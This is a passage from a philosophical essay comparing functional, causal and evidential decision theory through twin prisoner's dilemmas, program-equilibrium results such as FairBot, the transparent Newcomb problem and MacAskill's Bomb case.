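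### How often twins match, and why

Suppose the twins are not perfect copies, and whichever choice the agent makes, her twin makes the same one with probability r. Her conditional expectations are

Cooperate: r × $1,000,000

Defect: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperation comes out ahead when r exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

The case for cooperating depends on how much more likely the twin is to cooperate if the agent does than if she doesn't. With these payoffs, the difference has to exceed 0.1 percentage points. As with Newcomb's predictor, a high overall match rate is not enough. If 95% of people cooperate and everyone chooses independently, two strangers match 90.5% of the time, but neither learns anything about the other from her own choice.

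The threshold also depends on the stakes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz has each twin serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If r is the probability that the twins choose alike, the expected sentence is 10 − 9r years for staying silent and 5r for confessing, so silence is better only when r exceeds about 71%.

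An EDT agent needs only these conditional probabilities, whatever their source. An FDT agent also needs to know why the choices match. Suppose the organisers secretly give both members of each pair the same one of two drugs. One drug makes most people generous and the other makes most people grasping, without their noticing, and partners then match 90% of the time whichever choice they make. An EDT agent who can't tell which drug she has taken expects $900,000 from cooperating and $101,000 from defecting, so she cooperates. An FDT agent defects, because her partner's choice depends on the drug and not on what her own decision procedure returns. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure.

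Two agents' decisions are logically correlated when the correlation holds because the agents compute the same or a related function. FDT's advice depends on distinguishing this kind of correlation from a match that arises in some other way.

### The case for one decision in two places

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) removes every source of mismatch between the twins. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away and give both exactly the same inputs. The agent can't cooperate while its copy defects, or the reverse, so two of the four outcomes in the table never occur. Whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard also appears, with no delay, on its copy's whiteboard light-years away. Carlsmith concludes that you can "control" events with which you have no causal interaction.

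Carlsmith finds this extremely weird. A reply to him, *Notes on Can you control the past*, attributes much of the weirdness to a faulty framing. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm that both instances carry out, rather than as one instance controlling the other. In this view, there is only one choice, which appears in two places, so nothing has to travel between the whiteboards.

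A causal decision theorist can grant that the copies will match and still point out that defecting pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as they do for Newcomb's problem, that this comparison requires imagining that the agent's act changes while her twin's stays the same. They argue that each way of imagining alternatives has its own test of whether one act "dominates" another, meaning that it is sometimes better and never worse. If a player holds fixed the link between the twins, defection no longer dominates. Dominance is therefore not a neutral argument for CDT, but FDT also gets no independent support from passing its own test.

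In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation on different grounds, which he called "superrationality". If a symmetrical game has a rational answer, he argued, every rational player will find it, and each of them knows this. They should therefore consider only the outcomes in which they all choose alike, and pick the best one. In 1983 he tried a many-player prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, and fourteen defected.

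That result shows the risk of assuming that intelligent people will converge, though it doesn't refute Hofstadter, who could reply that the fourteen were mistaken. A superrational player also has to believe that the others are superrational, since she gets nothing if she cooperates with a committed defector. FDT doesn't require twins to be especially rational, so two agents with the same bad habits of thought are still twins. If two sensible people reach the same answer by different reasoning, an FDT agent has to ask whether anything connects the two lines of reasoning, while for Hofstadter their shared rationality is enough.

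Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to groups. Ten agents can each spend $1,000 to get into a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten independently choose to vote. If all ten follow CDT and know it, Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. FDT agents recognise that their decisions are linked, so they vote out of self-interest.

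The voting example is weaker than the twin case. A CDT agent should vote whenever she thinks the chance that the other nine all vote is above 0.1%. If she treats their votes as independent of one another, she needs to give each only about a 46% chance of voting. CDT agents who expect everyone to vote will therefore keep voting, and their difficulty is in coming to expect it. In the twin dilemma, no belief about the twin would lead a selfish CDT agent to cooperate.

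The last example concerns one person over time. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, while skipping a session is worth $1,000. A CDT agent sees that today's session is neither necessary nor sufficient for her later ones, so she stays at home every week. An FDT agent notices that next week's decision will be much like today's. If there are no relevant differences between them, she should expect to make the same choice each week, so she goes. How far the argument can rely on there being "no relevant differences" is a question for near-copies in general.

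Schwarz agrees that cooperating twins have an apparent advantage, and that similar situations have probably come up often in our evolutionary history. But he thinks twins can get this advantage without a new decision theory. Twins who follow CDT would stay silent if each cared as much about the other's sentence as about her own. With his numbers, silence is then better if the other twin is silent and equally good if she confesses. He would rather build a CDT agent who cares about others than a selfish FDT agent. Caring about others may well explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't tell us what selfish twins should do.

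### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

To decide, an FDT agent must consider what would follow if her procedure returned "defect". If it returns "cooperate" on her inputs, that supposition is counterpossible. Schwarz argues that the familiar ways of supposing something don't work in this case.

Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and derive a larger one. In these proofs, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose two deterministic twins have both defected. From a full description of their program, you can prove that if one twin had cooperated, the other would have too, and the first would have $1,000,000. You can also prove that if the first had cooperated, the other would still have defected, and the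 first would have nothing. If FDT's suppositions work this way, an FDT agent has no way to rank her options.

Suppose she blocks these proofs by insisting that some things stay fixed. She needs to remain certain of elementary arithmetic to add up her payoffs. But elementary arithmetic entails that her procedure returns "cooperate", so she now gives probability 1 to the axioms and 0 to something that follows from them. This violates classical probability, which requires P(B) to be at least as high as P(A) whenever A entails B. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of Joyce's, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as an expected utility maximiser. Schwarz replies that the theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes coherent probabilities under each supposition.

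He also worries about how far the supposition reaches. "My procedure returns 'defect' on this problem" is a claim about every agent who ever runs that procedure on that problem. If the procedure also answers a quite different problem, and the agent can't hold that answer fixed, FDT may recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They would like an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and update the agent's probabilities as if that sentence were true. With it she could ask, for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a ready-made graph, and she only follows its arrows. She avoids the contradictory proofs because she never derives consequences from the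 false statement. But whoever draws an arrow from her procedure to her twin's choice has already answered the question that the theory was supposed to settle.

Defenders reply that CDT also needs a structure from outside the theory, since a CDT agent starts from a causal graph and CDT doesn't specify how to draw it. Abram Demski, who works in the same tradition as Yudkowsky and Soares, makes this point in comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. Demski also doubts that the causal graph is easier to learn than the structure FDT needs. He imagines a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Every time the robot changes its move, the simulation's move changes too. The robot might conclude that it controls the simulation before it works out that the two are running on separate computers.

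The parallel with CDT is only partial, because only causal graphs come with an established method for drawing them from observation. Schwarz also denies that causal decision theorists need impossible suppositions. He thinks that when they ask what would happen if you took one box, they are imagining a possible situation in which your decision procedure returns "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares see a smaller gap. They argue that a deterministic agent can perform only one act, so a CDT agent who weighs several is also imagining things that can't happen. But only her physical make-up and history rule out the other acts, which is a weaker kind of impossibility than that of a false sum being true.

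Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who defects here", which is possible, since such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, but conclude that it doesn't help. In the twins' case, an agent who imagines being the kind of person who defects still has to choose whether to hold fixed her twin's similarity to her, in which case the twin defects too, or her twin's actual character, in which case the twin cooperates.

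Demski points to a better answer to the problem with probabilities, logical induction, which is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims that one has neither proved nor refuted. It doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, so it suits one who is still deliberating and hasn't yet worked out what her procedure returns. But Demski says the method has so far produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT's, and he calls specifying the right one a "grave difficulty".

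### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill thinks no fact settles whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write negative numbers without a dash and positive numbers with one, it runs the same algorithm in another notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary. Whether an FDT agent should cooperate or defect then depends on how her twin's behaviour is interpreted.

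A looser standard for what counts as running the same algorithm would create the opposite problem. If any suitable mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, very many things are running the agent's procedure. MacAskill supposes that some process in the US economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's procedure. When the agent imagines choosing differently, she would also have to imagine a different economy.

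David Chalmers's account of implementation addresses the looser standard. Roughly, a physical system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computational state and would go through the right transitions from every possible state, not just the ones that actually occur. A rock or an economy that happens to pass through a convenient series of states doesn't meet this condition. A reader commenting on a more recent attack on FDT also applied Chalmers's account to the calculators and concluded that they run the same algorithm with different labels. The account makes implementation objective, but a single system can still implement several computations at once, so an FDT agent would need to know which of them count.

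The two algorithms may not need to be identical for an agent to treat their decisions as one. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, one commenter replied that the essay's two calculators are isomorphic: each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. If the foreign calculator shows −7336, you know what ours shows. The commenter added that an agent can likewise consider the consequences of choosing "two-box" while her simulation chooses "deux boîtes".

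To apply the same idea to twins, suppose the agent is a program in a red room and her twin is a program in a blue room. The programs are written in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent assumes that her procedure cooperates in her situation, so there is a step-by-step record of the computation that leads to cooperation. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record and it is still a valid computation, the procedure also cooperates in a blue room. Translating a program from one language into the other never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates too. By the same reasoning, if her procedure defects, her twin defects.

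This replaces the question "Is it the same algorithm?" with "Can I derive the other output from mine?", which has a definite answer in cases like these. It resolves the calculator example, since a change of notation never blocks the derivation. But it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because one of the agent's two assumptions is false, and a sufficiently powerful reasoner could derive anything from it. The method therefore needs a rule that allows derivations that use the translation and excludes those that exploit the contradiction.

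### Near-copies

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Adelstein (2026), who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, applies the objection to pairs whose procedures are similar but can't be translated into each other, such as you and your brother, you and someone almost exactly like you, or two successive versions of an AI model. He thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether one procedure would have returned something else if the other had. Predictors rarely run exact simulations either, so he concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem.

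One repair is to ask what you would expect your near-copy to do if you learned that your own procedure cooperates. Adelstein argues that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT and brings back the smoking lesion problem. Learning that your procedure chooses to smoke would make you more confident that you have the lesion, so the revised theory implies that you should refrain. FDT's defenders might count only correlations with the outputs of other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. Adelstein then imagines a harmless lesion and an algorithm that checks for it. If the algorithm finds the lesion, it damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your choice is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so the theory again implies that you should refrain. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant likenesses, such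 as telling similar jokes, and isn't just the correlation between their choices, but he can't see what that measure could be.

Let s be the agent's probability that the near-copy's choice follows the output of her own procedure. With the original payoffs, a very rough estimate of s is enough. If the near-copy's choice doesn't follow her procedure, it cooperates with some fixed probability whatever she does, which adds the same amount to the expected value of both options. Defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way, so the expected value of cooperating is higher by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, and she should cooperate if s is above 0.1%. With Schwarz's prison sentences, the threshold lies between 20% and about 56%, depending on how likely the near-copy is to stay silent anyway, so a functional decision theorist would need a much better estimate of s.

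Adelstein could fairly ask what s is the probability of. In some cases there is an answer. Two programs may greet their users differently but call the same subroutine when they choose, and anyone who reads the code can see that. Nobody can point to a shared subroutine in two brothers. They may have talked over such dilemmas for years and come to reason about them in much the same way, but it is unclear how far that makes their decisions one. Unless someone explains this, FDT's advice is much clearer for copied software than for people.

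Adelstein also finds a paradox. In his case, someone who has been psychologically identical to you right up to the prisoner's dilemma defects. Given that she defects, you should defect. But then you are both running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you aren't running the same algorithm, so you should defect. He allows that if you base your choice on hers, you have an input she lacked and are no longer her twin. He therefore asks what you have most reason to do, whether or not you know what she did. The paradox comes from switching between two ways of treating her choice. A functional decision theorist will say that she would not have defected if your shared procedure had returned "cooperate", while a causal decision theorist will hold her defection fixed.

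### Signs, models and cases in between

MacAskill's remaining objection concerns predictors who don't model the agent. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might predict from the agent's nationality. An FDT agent would then take both boxes, as she would if he predicted from her date of birth. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

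Demski accepts that an FDT agent might take both boxes in such cases, and doubts that she should want to do otherwise. The nationality example supports him. An Englishwoman who knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English gets nothing by taking one box. Even an EDT agent who knows her own nationality would take both, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Demski also thinks a sign can carry a weak logical link. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shapes how they think about such choices. If a Scot who read it imagines her reasoning leading to a different conclusion, she should perhaps imagine the same for the other readers. This would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on, though probably not enough to change his forecast.

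If both signs and models can serve for prediction, there will be cases in between, and MacAskill expects FDT's advice to change abruptly somewhere among them. He starts with a physical condition, like the lesion, that both inclines people to take one box and directly causes money to be in that box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Next, another person looks for the condition and puts in the money if he finds it. MacAskill assumes that the FDT agent now takes only one box, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through a person. He also imagines making the condition itself slightly more complicated and agent-like at each step, until it amounts to a predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

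A MIRI employee who replied to MacAskill denied that the advice changes when another person reads the condition. If the condition comes before the agent's decision and doesn't depend on it, then a forecast made only by checking for the condition doesn't depend on the decision either. The agent should therefore take both boxes whether or not anyone checks. This seems right, and it answers the version of the objection with an onlooker.

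Several defenders answered the gradual version by saying that every theory of maximising has sudden jumps. If one hotel slowly raises its price past its rival's, at some point a traveller switches hotels over a penny. The comparison works only if the link between choice and forecast comes in degrees. In the near-copy calculation above, the advantage of cooperating shrinks smoothly as s falls, and the agent switches at the point where she is indifferent, so an error there costs her almost nothing. But if a process either implements her procedure or doesn't, and she knows which, s goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the advantage of cooperating jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000 because of a change that nobody would otherwise notice. FDT's defenders need a theory in which dependence comes in degrees, and they don't have one yet.

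### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists can get cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without supposing anything impossible, by having programs play it. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, building on earlier work by R. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and others. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

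*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, describes a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the twin payoffs, two IsMeBots earn $1,000,000 each. A player who submits anything else makes her opponent's IsMeBot defect, so she gets $1,000 at most. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, although defection is still the better move against any fixed choice by the other side. But if one player adds even a comment to her code, which doesn't change what it does, the two programs defect against each other.

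*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than getting stuck waiting for each other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and let □P mean that P has a proof in the formal system T that the programs use.

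1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. T can verify this from FairBot's code, so T proves □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, whenever T proves □P → P, it also proves P.
3. So P has a proof. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

A player can't exploit FairBot by submitting a program that defects against it. If T is sound, meaning it proves only truths, FairBot will find no proof that this program cooperates, so it will defect too. Unlike IsMeBot, FairBot doesn't change its decision because of a stray comment in its opponent's code, since it looks for a proof about what its opponent does. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources.

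A program can also do without proofs by cooperating outright with some small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but the chain almost certainly ends in outright cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that these programs also cooperate with proof-based ones.

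These results bear on Adelstein's challenge about near-copies. Even when different people write two programs on different principles, it can still be provable how the programs' choices are connected. FairBot also avoids Schwarz's objection, because it only checks whether a certain proof exists, without evaluating what would happen if it acted differently. Demski mentions a proof-based version of updateless decision theory that does compare its own possible acts. It counts an act as possible if it fits a standard logic of provability, so even a deterministic agent has well-defined alternatives.

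But a causal decision theorist can accept all of these theorems. Submitting FairBot is an ordinary causal choice, because the opponent's program will read its code and respond to it. The theorems also assume that each program can read the other's true and complete code, and that the code determines the program's move. The twins, in their separate rooms, have no code to read. The theorems show that logical links between different agents can be exact and discoverable, but not that an agent who knows of such a link should act as if she controlled both agents' choices.

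Software comes closest to the twins in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so they expect AI systems to face such dilemmas with each other frequently. Two copies of a program will usually have received different inputs, like the twins in the red and blue rooms, which matters only if the difference affects the choice. Many programs also choose partly at random. Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability c, and their random draws are independent. Each copy's expected payoff is then c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000. Both copies still use the same c, and raising it to 1 is best for each of them.

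## Boxes whose contents you can see: a million dollars and a bomb

Neither twin can see what the other has done, and the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see what the predictor put in the opaque box. Perhaps the case for cooperating or taking one box depends on this ignorance. Two further problems test this by letting the agent see what the predictor has left her, a million dollars in one and a bomb in the other, before she chooses.

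### The transparent Newcomb problem

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the sums of money and the predictor's 99% accuracy are unchanged, but both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million in the large box if and only if he expected that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the small one. She arrives and sees that both boxes are full.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent also takes both, for the same reason that she refuses to pay the driver once she is in the city. She can already see what is in the large box, so her choice gives her no new evidence about it. The predictor nearly always foresees this, so both kinds of agent usually find the large box empty and get $1,000. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind, and she usually sees a million dollars in the large box.

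Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker's choice over again.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|
| The driver forecasts whether she would pay in the city | The predictor forecasts whether she would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full |
| He takes her to the city | He fills the large box |
| She sees that she is in the city | She sees the million |
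| She pays him $1,000 | She leaves $1,000 behind |
| He leaves her in the desert | He leaves the large box empty |

The payoffs also match those in the transparent problem if you add $1,001,000 to every outcome of the hitchhiker's story and assume that an agent who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. A rescued payer then goes from −$1,000 to $1,000,000, a rescued refuser from $0 to $1,001,000, and a traveller left in the desert from −$1,000,000 to $1,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which choice has the higher expected utility, so someone who cares only about these payoffs should treat the two cases alike.

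Many people still want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Part of the reason is that cheating a rescuer is ungrateful, but Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the stories also make different losses vivid, death in the desert in one and the money left in a box in the other. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems fair, but it doesn't tell us which intuition to give up, and someone could equally decide that the traveller should keep her money.

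The two cases differ in more than framing, because the traveller usually makes a promise and the agent with the boxes does not. On Gauthier's account, it can be rational to honour an assurance even when breaking it would leave you better off, so his followers can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes.

### Weighing what she knows to be false

An FDT agent's decision procedure gives one output if she sees a full box and may give another if she sees an empty one. She has seen a full box, so she asks what her output for a full box should be. In her graph, the forecast depends on that output. The forecast determines what she sees, and what she sees determines which output she acts on.

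Suppose her procedure returns "one box" on seeing a full box. There is a 99% chance that the predictor forecasts this and she gets $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that he errs and leaves the large box empty, in which case she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If her procedure instead returns "two boxes", there is a 1% chance that he errs and she gets $1,001,000, and a 99% chance that she finds the large box empty and gets $1,000. The totals are

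One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint $10,010 as "$110,00" in their version of the second sum.) One-boxing is worth $10 more here than with an opaque box, because the agent can see when the predictor has wrongly left the large box empty and then take the $1,000.

The second sum is strange because it gives a 99% chance to an empty box while she is looking at a full one. What she sees only determines which output she evaluates, so the empty box stays in the sum. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, she regards her current thoughts as the procedure for responding to a full box. The predictor has already worked through that procedure, and her body may or may not be carrying it out. If the procedure returns "two boxes", her body probably isn't carrying it out, because the predictor would have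 shown her an empty box.

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT can require an agent to judge an act only by scenarios in which she doesn't perform it. His example is blackmail, but the same thing happens here if the predictor is infallible. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing a million never sees a million, so she evaluates taking two full boxes by considering only scenarios in which one of them is empty.

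Schwarz takes this to show that FDT doesn't evaluate what would happen if she took both boxes. In the ordinary English sense of those words, she would get $1,001,000. He advises FDT's defenders to drop their claims about such conditionals and say openly that they are instead supposing that FDT returns "two boxes" in this problem. This wouldn't change any of their verdicts, but they would then have to explain why an agent who can see the money should base her choice on that supposition.

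The wording of the prediction also matters. Drescher's predictor considers only how the agent would respond to a full box, so an FDT agent who finds the large box empty is free to take the $1,000. In Schwarz's version, a demon predicts whether she will take one box or two, without specifying what she will see. If she would take one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty, either prediction would come true, so the demon could leave the box empty and still be right. To be sure of a million from a reliable demon, she would have to be willing to leave the $1,000 even if she sees that the large box is empty. This is why Schwarz can say that a CDT agent does better whatever she sees.

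### Acting as if you had signed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment. Before the predictor makes his forecast, a CDT or EDT agent who knew what was coming would pay up to $979,010 for a contract that forced her to leave the $1,000 behind. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had.

But the fact that someone would have bound herself doesn't usually give her a reason to act as if she had. Suppose a homeowner forgot to insure her house last year, and it didn't burn down. She would have bought a policy if she had remembered, but she has no reason to send the insurer a year's premium now, because it would buy her nothing. The contract in the transparent problem is valuable to a CDT agent because signing it causes the predictor to fill the box. Leaving the $1,000 behind afterwards has no effect on what the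 box contains.

A functional decision theorist can reply that the homeowner's story has no predictor. Suppose the insurer had covered exactly the people it expected to pay at the end of the year. Her cover would then have depended on what she does now, and paying late would look less foolish. This is a good reply, but it relies on the claim that she should take account of a forecast she can no longer affect. A CDT agent rejects that claim, so the argument from precommitment gives such an agent no independent reason to accept FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this argument gets its "teeth" from the greater utility that FDT agents achieve.

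Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT doesn't endorse its own use. If a CDT agent could rewrite herself, she would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but continue using it for any already under way. They doubt that a theory with this consequence can be the correct account of rational choice. Burgess accepts the consequence, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce did too in a 2015 conversation.

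In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares says that anyone able to commit herself should commit now to acting as FDT recommends in every problem that begins in her future, and that CDT agents should agree. He concedes that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to do so in problems that began in the past, because CDT is internally consistent. He is addressing human beings, who aren't true CDT agents and can give up a theory if its verdicts seem bad enough.

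Soares says that if he were standing in front of two full boxes, he would act as he would have committed to act. Someone else might find the extra $1,000 too tempting, but he thinks this would show only that people can lack the will to follow the correct theory. His correspondent agrees that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand, but thinks that an agent who cares about her own life from now on, and not about other instances of her algorithm, should do whatever is best for her given what she has learned.

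### Paying for a blindfold

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, because she can ignore it if it is of no use.

Suppose an EDT agent can put on a blindfold before she reaches the boxes. The predictor foresees this and bases his forecast on what she will do while blindfolded. She then faces the original Newcomb's problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she could see, she would take both boxes and expect $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent would pay up to $10 to see, because she could then collect the $1,000 if the large box were empty.

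This argument counts only against EDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she has no reason to pay for it.

It also doesn't seem irrational in general to pay to avoid information. Imagine two farmers who know that lightning will destroy one of their barns this year, and who think each barn equally likely to be hit. Both would agree now to share the loss. But if a forecaster first tells them which barn will be hit, the farmer whose barn is safe will refuse. Both might therefore pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they have an agreement, and it would be odd to call either of them irrational. The usual rule against paying to avoid information applies to an agent whose information affects only her own choices. It can fail when other people's conduct also depends on the information, or on what they expect her to do with it.

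Updateless farmers could avoid this problem. If each knew the other reasoned the same way, the lucky one would share the loss even after hearing the forecast. But the farmers never agreed to share it, so she would need the same justification as someone who honours a contract she never signed.

### MacAskill's Bomb

The hitchhiker and the one-boxer each give up $1,000 and keep something worth a thousand times as much. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which an FDT agent gives up her life and gets nothing in return.

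An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her to predict her choice. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. He also left a note explaining that he expected her to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. She has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and nobody will predict her actions again, so she can't gain anything later by showing that she sticks to her principles.

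MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and this matters for the same reason as in Schwarz's version of the transparent problem. An agent who avoids bombs would take Left if it were empty and Right if it weren't, so either forecast would come true. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what she will do when she sees a bomb in Left.

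Let L be the loss, in dollars, that would be as bad for her as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb, she sees one only when the predictor errs, so she expects to lose L/10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she almost always sees a bomb and pays $100. Left is the better policy when

L < $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

Paying $100 to avoid a one in 10²⁴ risk of death makes sense only if your life is worth at least a hundred trillion trillion dollars to you. People don't act as though their lives were worth nearly that much. Someone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a risk of death many trillions of times greater than that. Judged in advance, Left is clearly the better policy, and an FDT agent takes it.

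But she can see the bomb. If she takes Left now, she will burn to death, and if she takes Right, she will lose $100 and go on with a happy life. CDT and EDT agents both take Right.

The case doesn't require such an accurate predictor. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's story, Left is the better policy whenever the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases. With an error rate of one in a million, the agent should still take the bomb according to FDT, and nobody can dismiss our reaction as a failure to grasp very large numbers.

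Another difference from the transparent Newcomb problem makes Bomb harder for FDT. When a one-boxer sees a million dollars, the predictor has nearly always judged her correctly, and the money is there because of her disposition. An agent who would take Left sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a very unlikely mistake about her. Soares says he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes, but nobody wants to see the bomb. An FDT agent who takes Left acts for the sake of an outcome that she can see didn't happen.

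### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill uses Bomb to support a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what the world is like and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, and FDT violates it. He considers FDT's verdict in Bomb much more implausible than even the worst verdicts of CDT and EDT.

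One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that on some views of evidence, an agent gives probability 1 to whatever her evidence includes, which could include the bomb, and that he could also restate the principle for agents who are almost certain. The restatement seems right, since a tiny doubt about whether the bomb is real would hardly make Left more attractive.

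Beyond Bomb, Guaranteed Payoffs also requires the agent to take both transparent boxes, and the traveller to keep her $1,000 if she cares only about her life and her money. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT*, an AI alignment researcher objected that the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour. Anyone who thinks the selfish traveller should pay must agree, so the principle isn't a neutral premise for arguing against FDT. MacAskill's argument is only as strong as our reaction to cases like Bomb, though most people react very strongly.

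A functional decision theorist could accept a narrower principle that applies only to agents who were certain from the start. It would cover someone choosing between a $1 note and a $100 note with no predictor involved. It wouldn't cover Bomb, because the agent didn't know whether there would be a bomb until she looked. This principle fits FDT's verdicts, but it gives no reason to think her earlier uncertainty still matters once she has looked.

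### Making the bomb inconsistent

Soares gave a general defence of such choices in the MIRI exchange, two years before Bomb. He argued that all decision-making works by making bad outcomes inconsistent. Suppose a deterministic program predicts the result of each of several acts and returns the act with the best predicted result. It can return only that act, so the other "possibilities" it considered were inconsistent with its code from the start. Programmers write it this way so that returning a worse act would be a contradiction.

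Soares applies this to stories that describe what an agent will do. In the cosmic ray problem, we can tell a CDT agent that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her brain. She takes the $100 anyway, so our description of her is false. Soares thinks a decision theory is better if certain unpleasant stories can't be true of the agents who follow it.

Now suppose the predictor in Bomb never errs. When he imagines the agent seeing a bomb, he works out that she would take Left, so he leaves Left empty. The scenario in which she sees a bomb and takes Left exists only in his imagination. Soares writes of such cases that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Soares suggests that the agent think of herself as not yet knowing whether her situation is contradictory.

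This is a good answer if the predictor is infallible, because then no agent who would take Left ever burns. But MacAskill's predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, so there is no contradiction in an agent taking Left in front of a real bomb and dying. Soares says that the point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible "or at least very unlikely", and FDT does make this one very unlikely. That supports Left as a policy, which MacAskill needn't deny, but it doesn't help the agent once the predictor has erred.

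Some defenders reply that the agent may herself be the predictor's simulation, a possibility that Neal raises for Newcomb's problem. If she is, taking Left could lead the predictor to leave the real box empty. Adelstein responds that we can stipulate that the simulated agent isn't conscious, so the real one knows that she is real. Adelstein also argues that if a self-interested agent were the simulation, she would care about herself and not about saving $100 for someone else.

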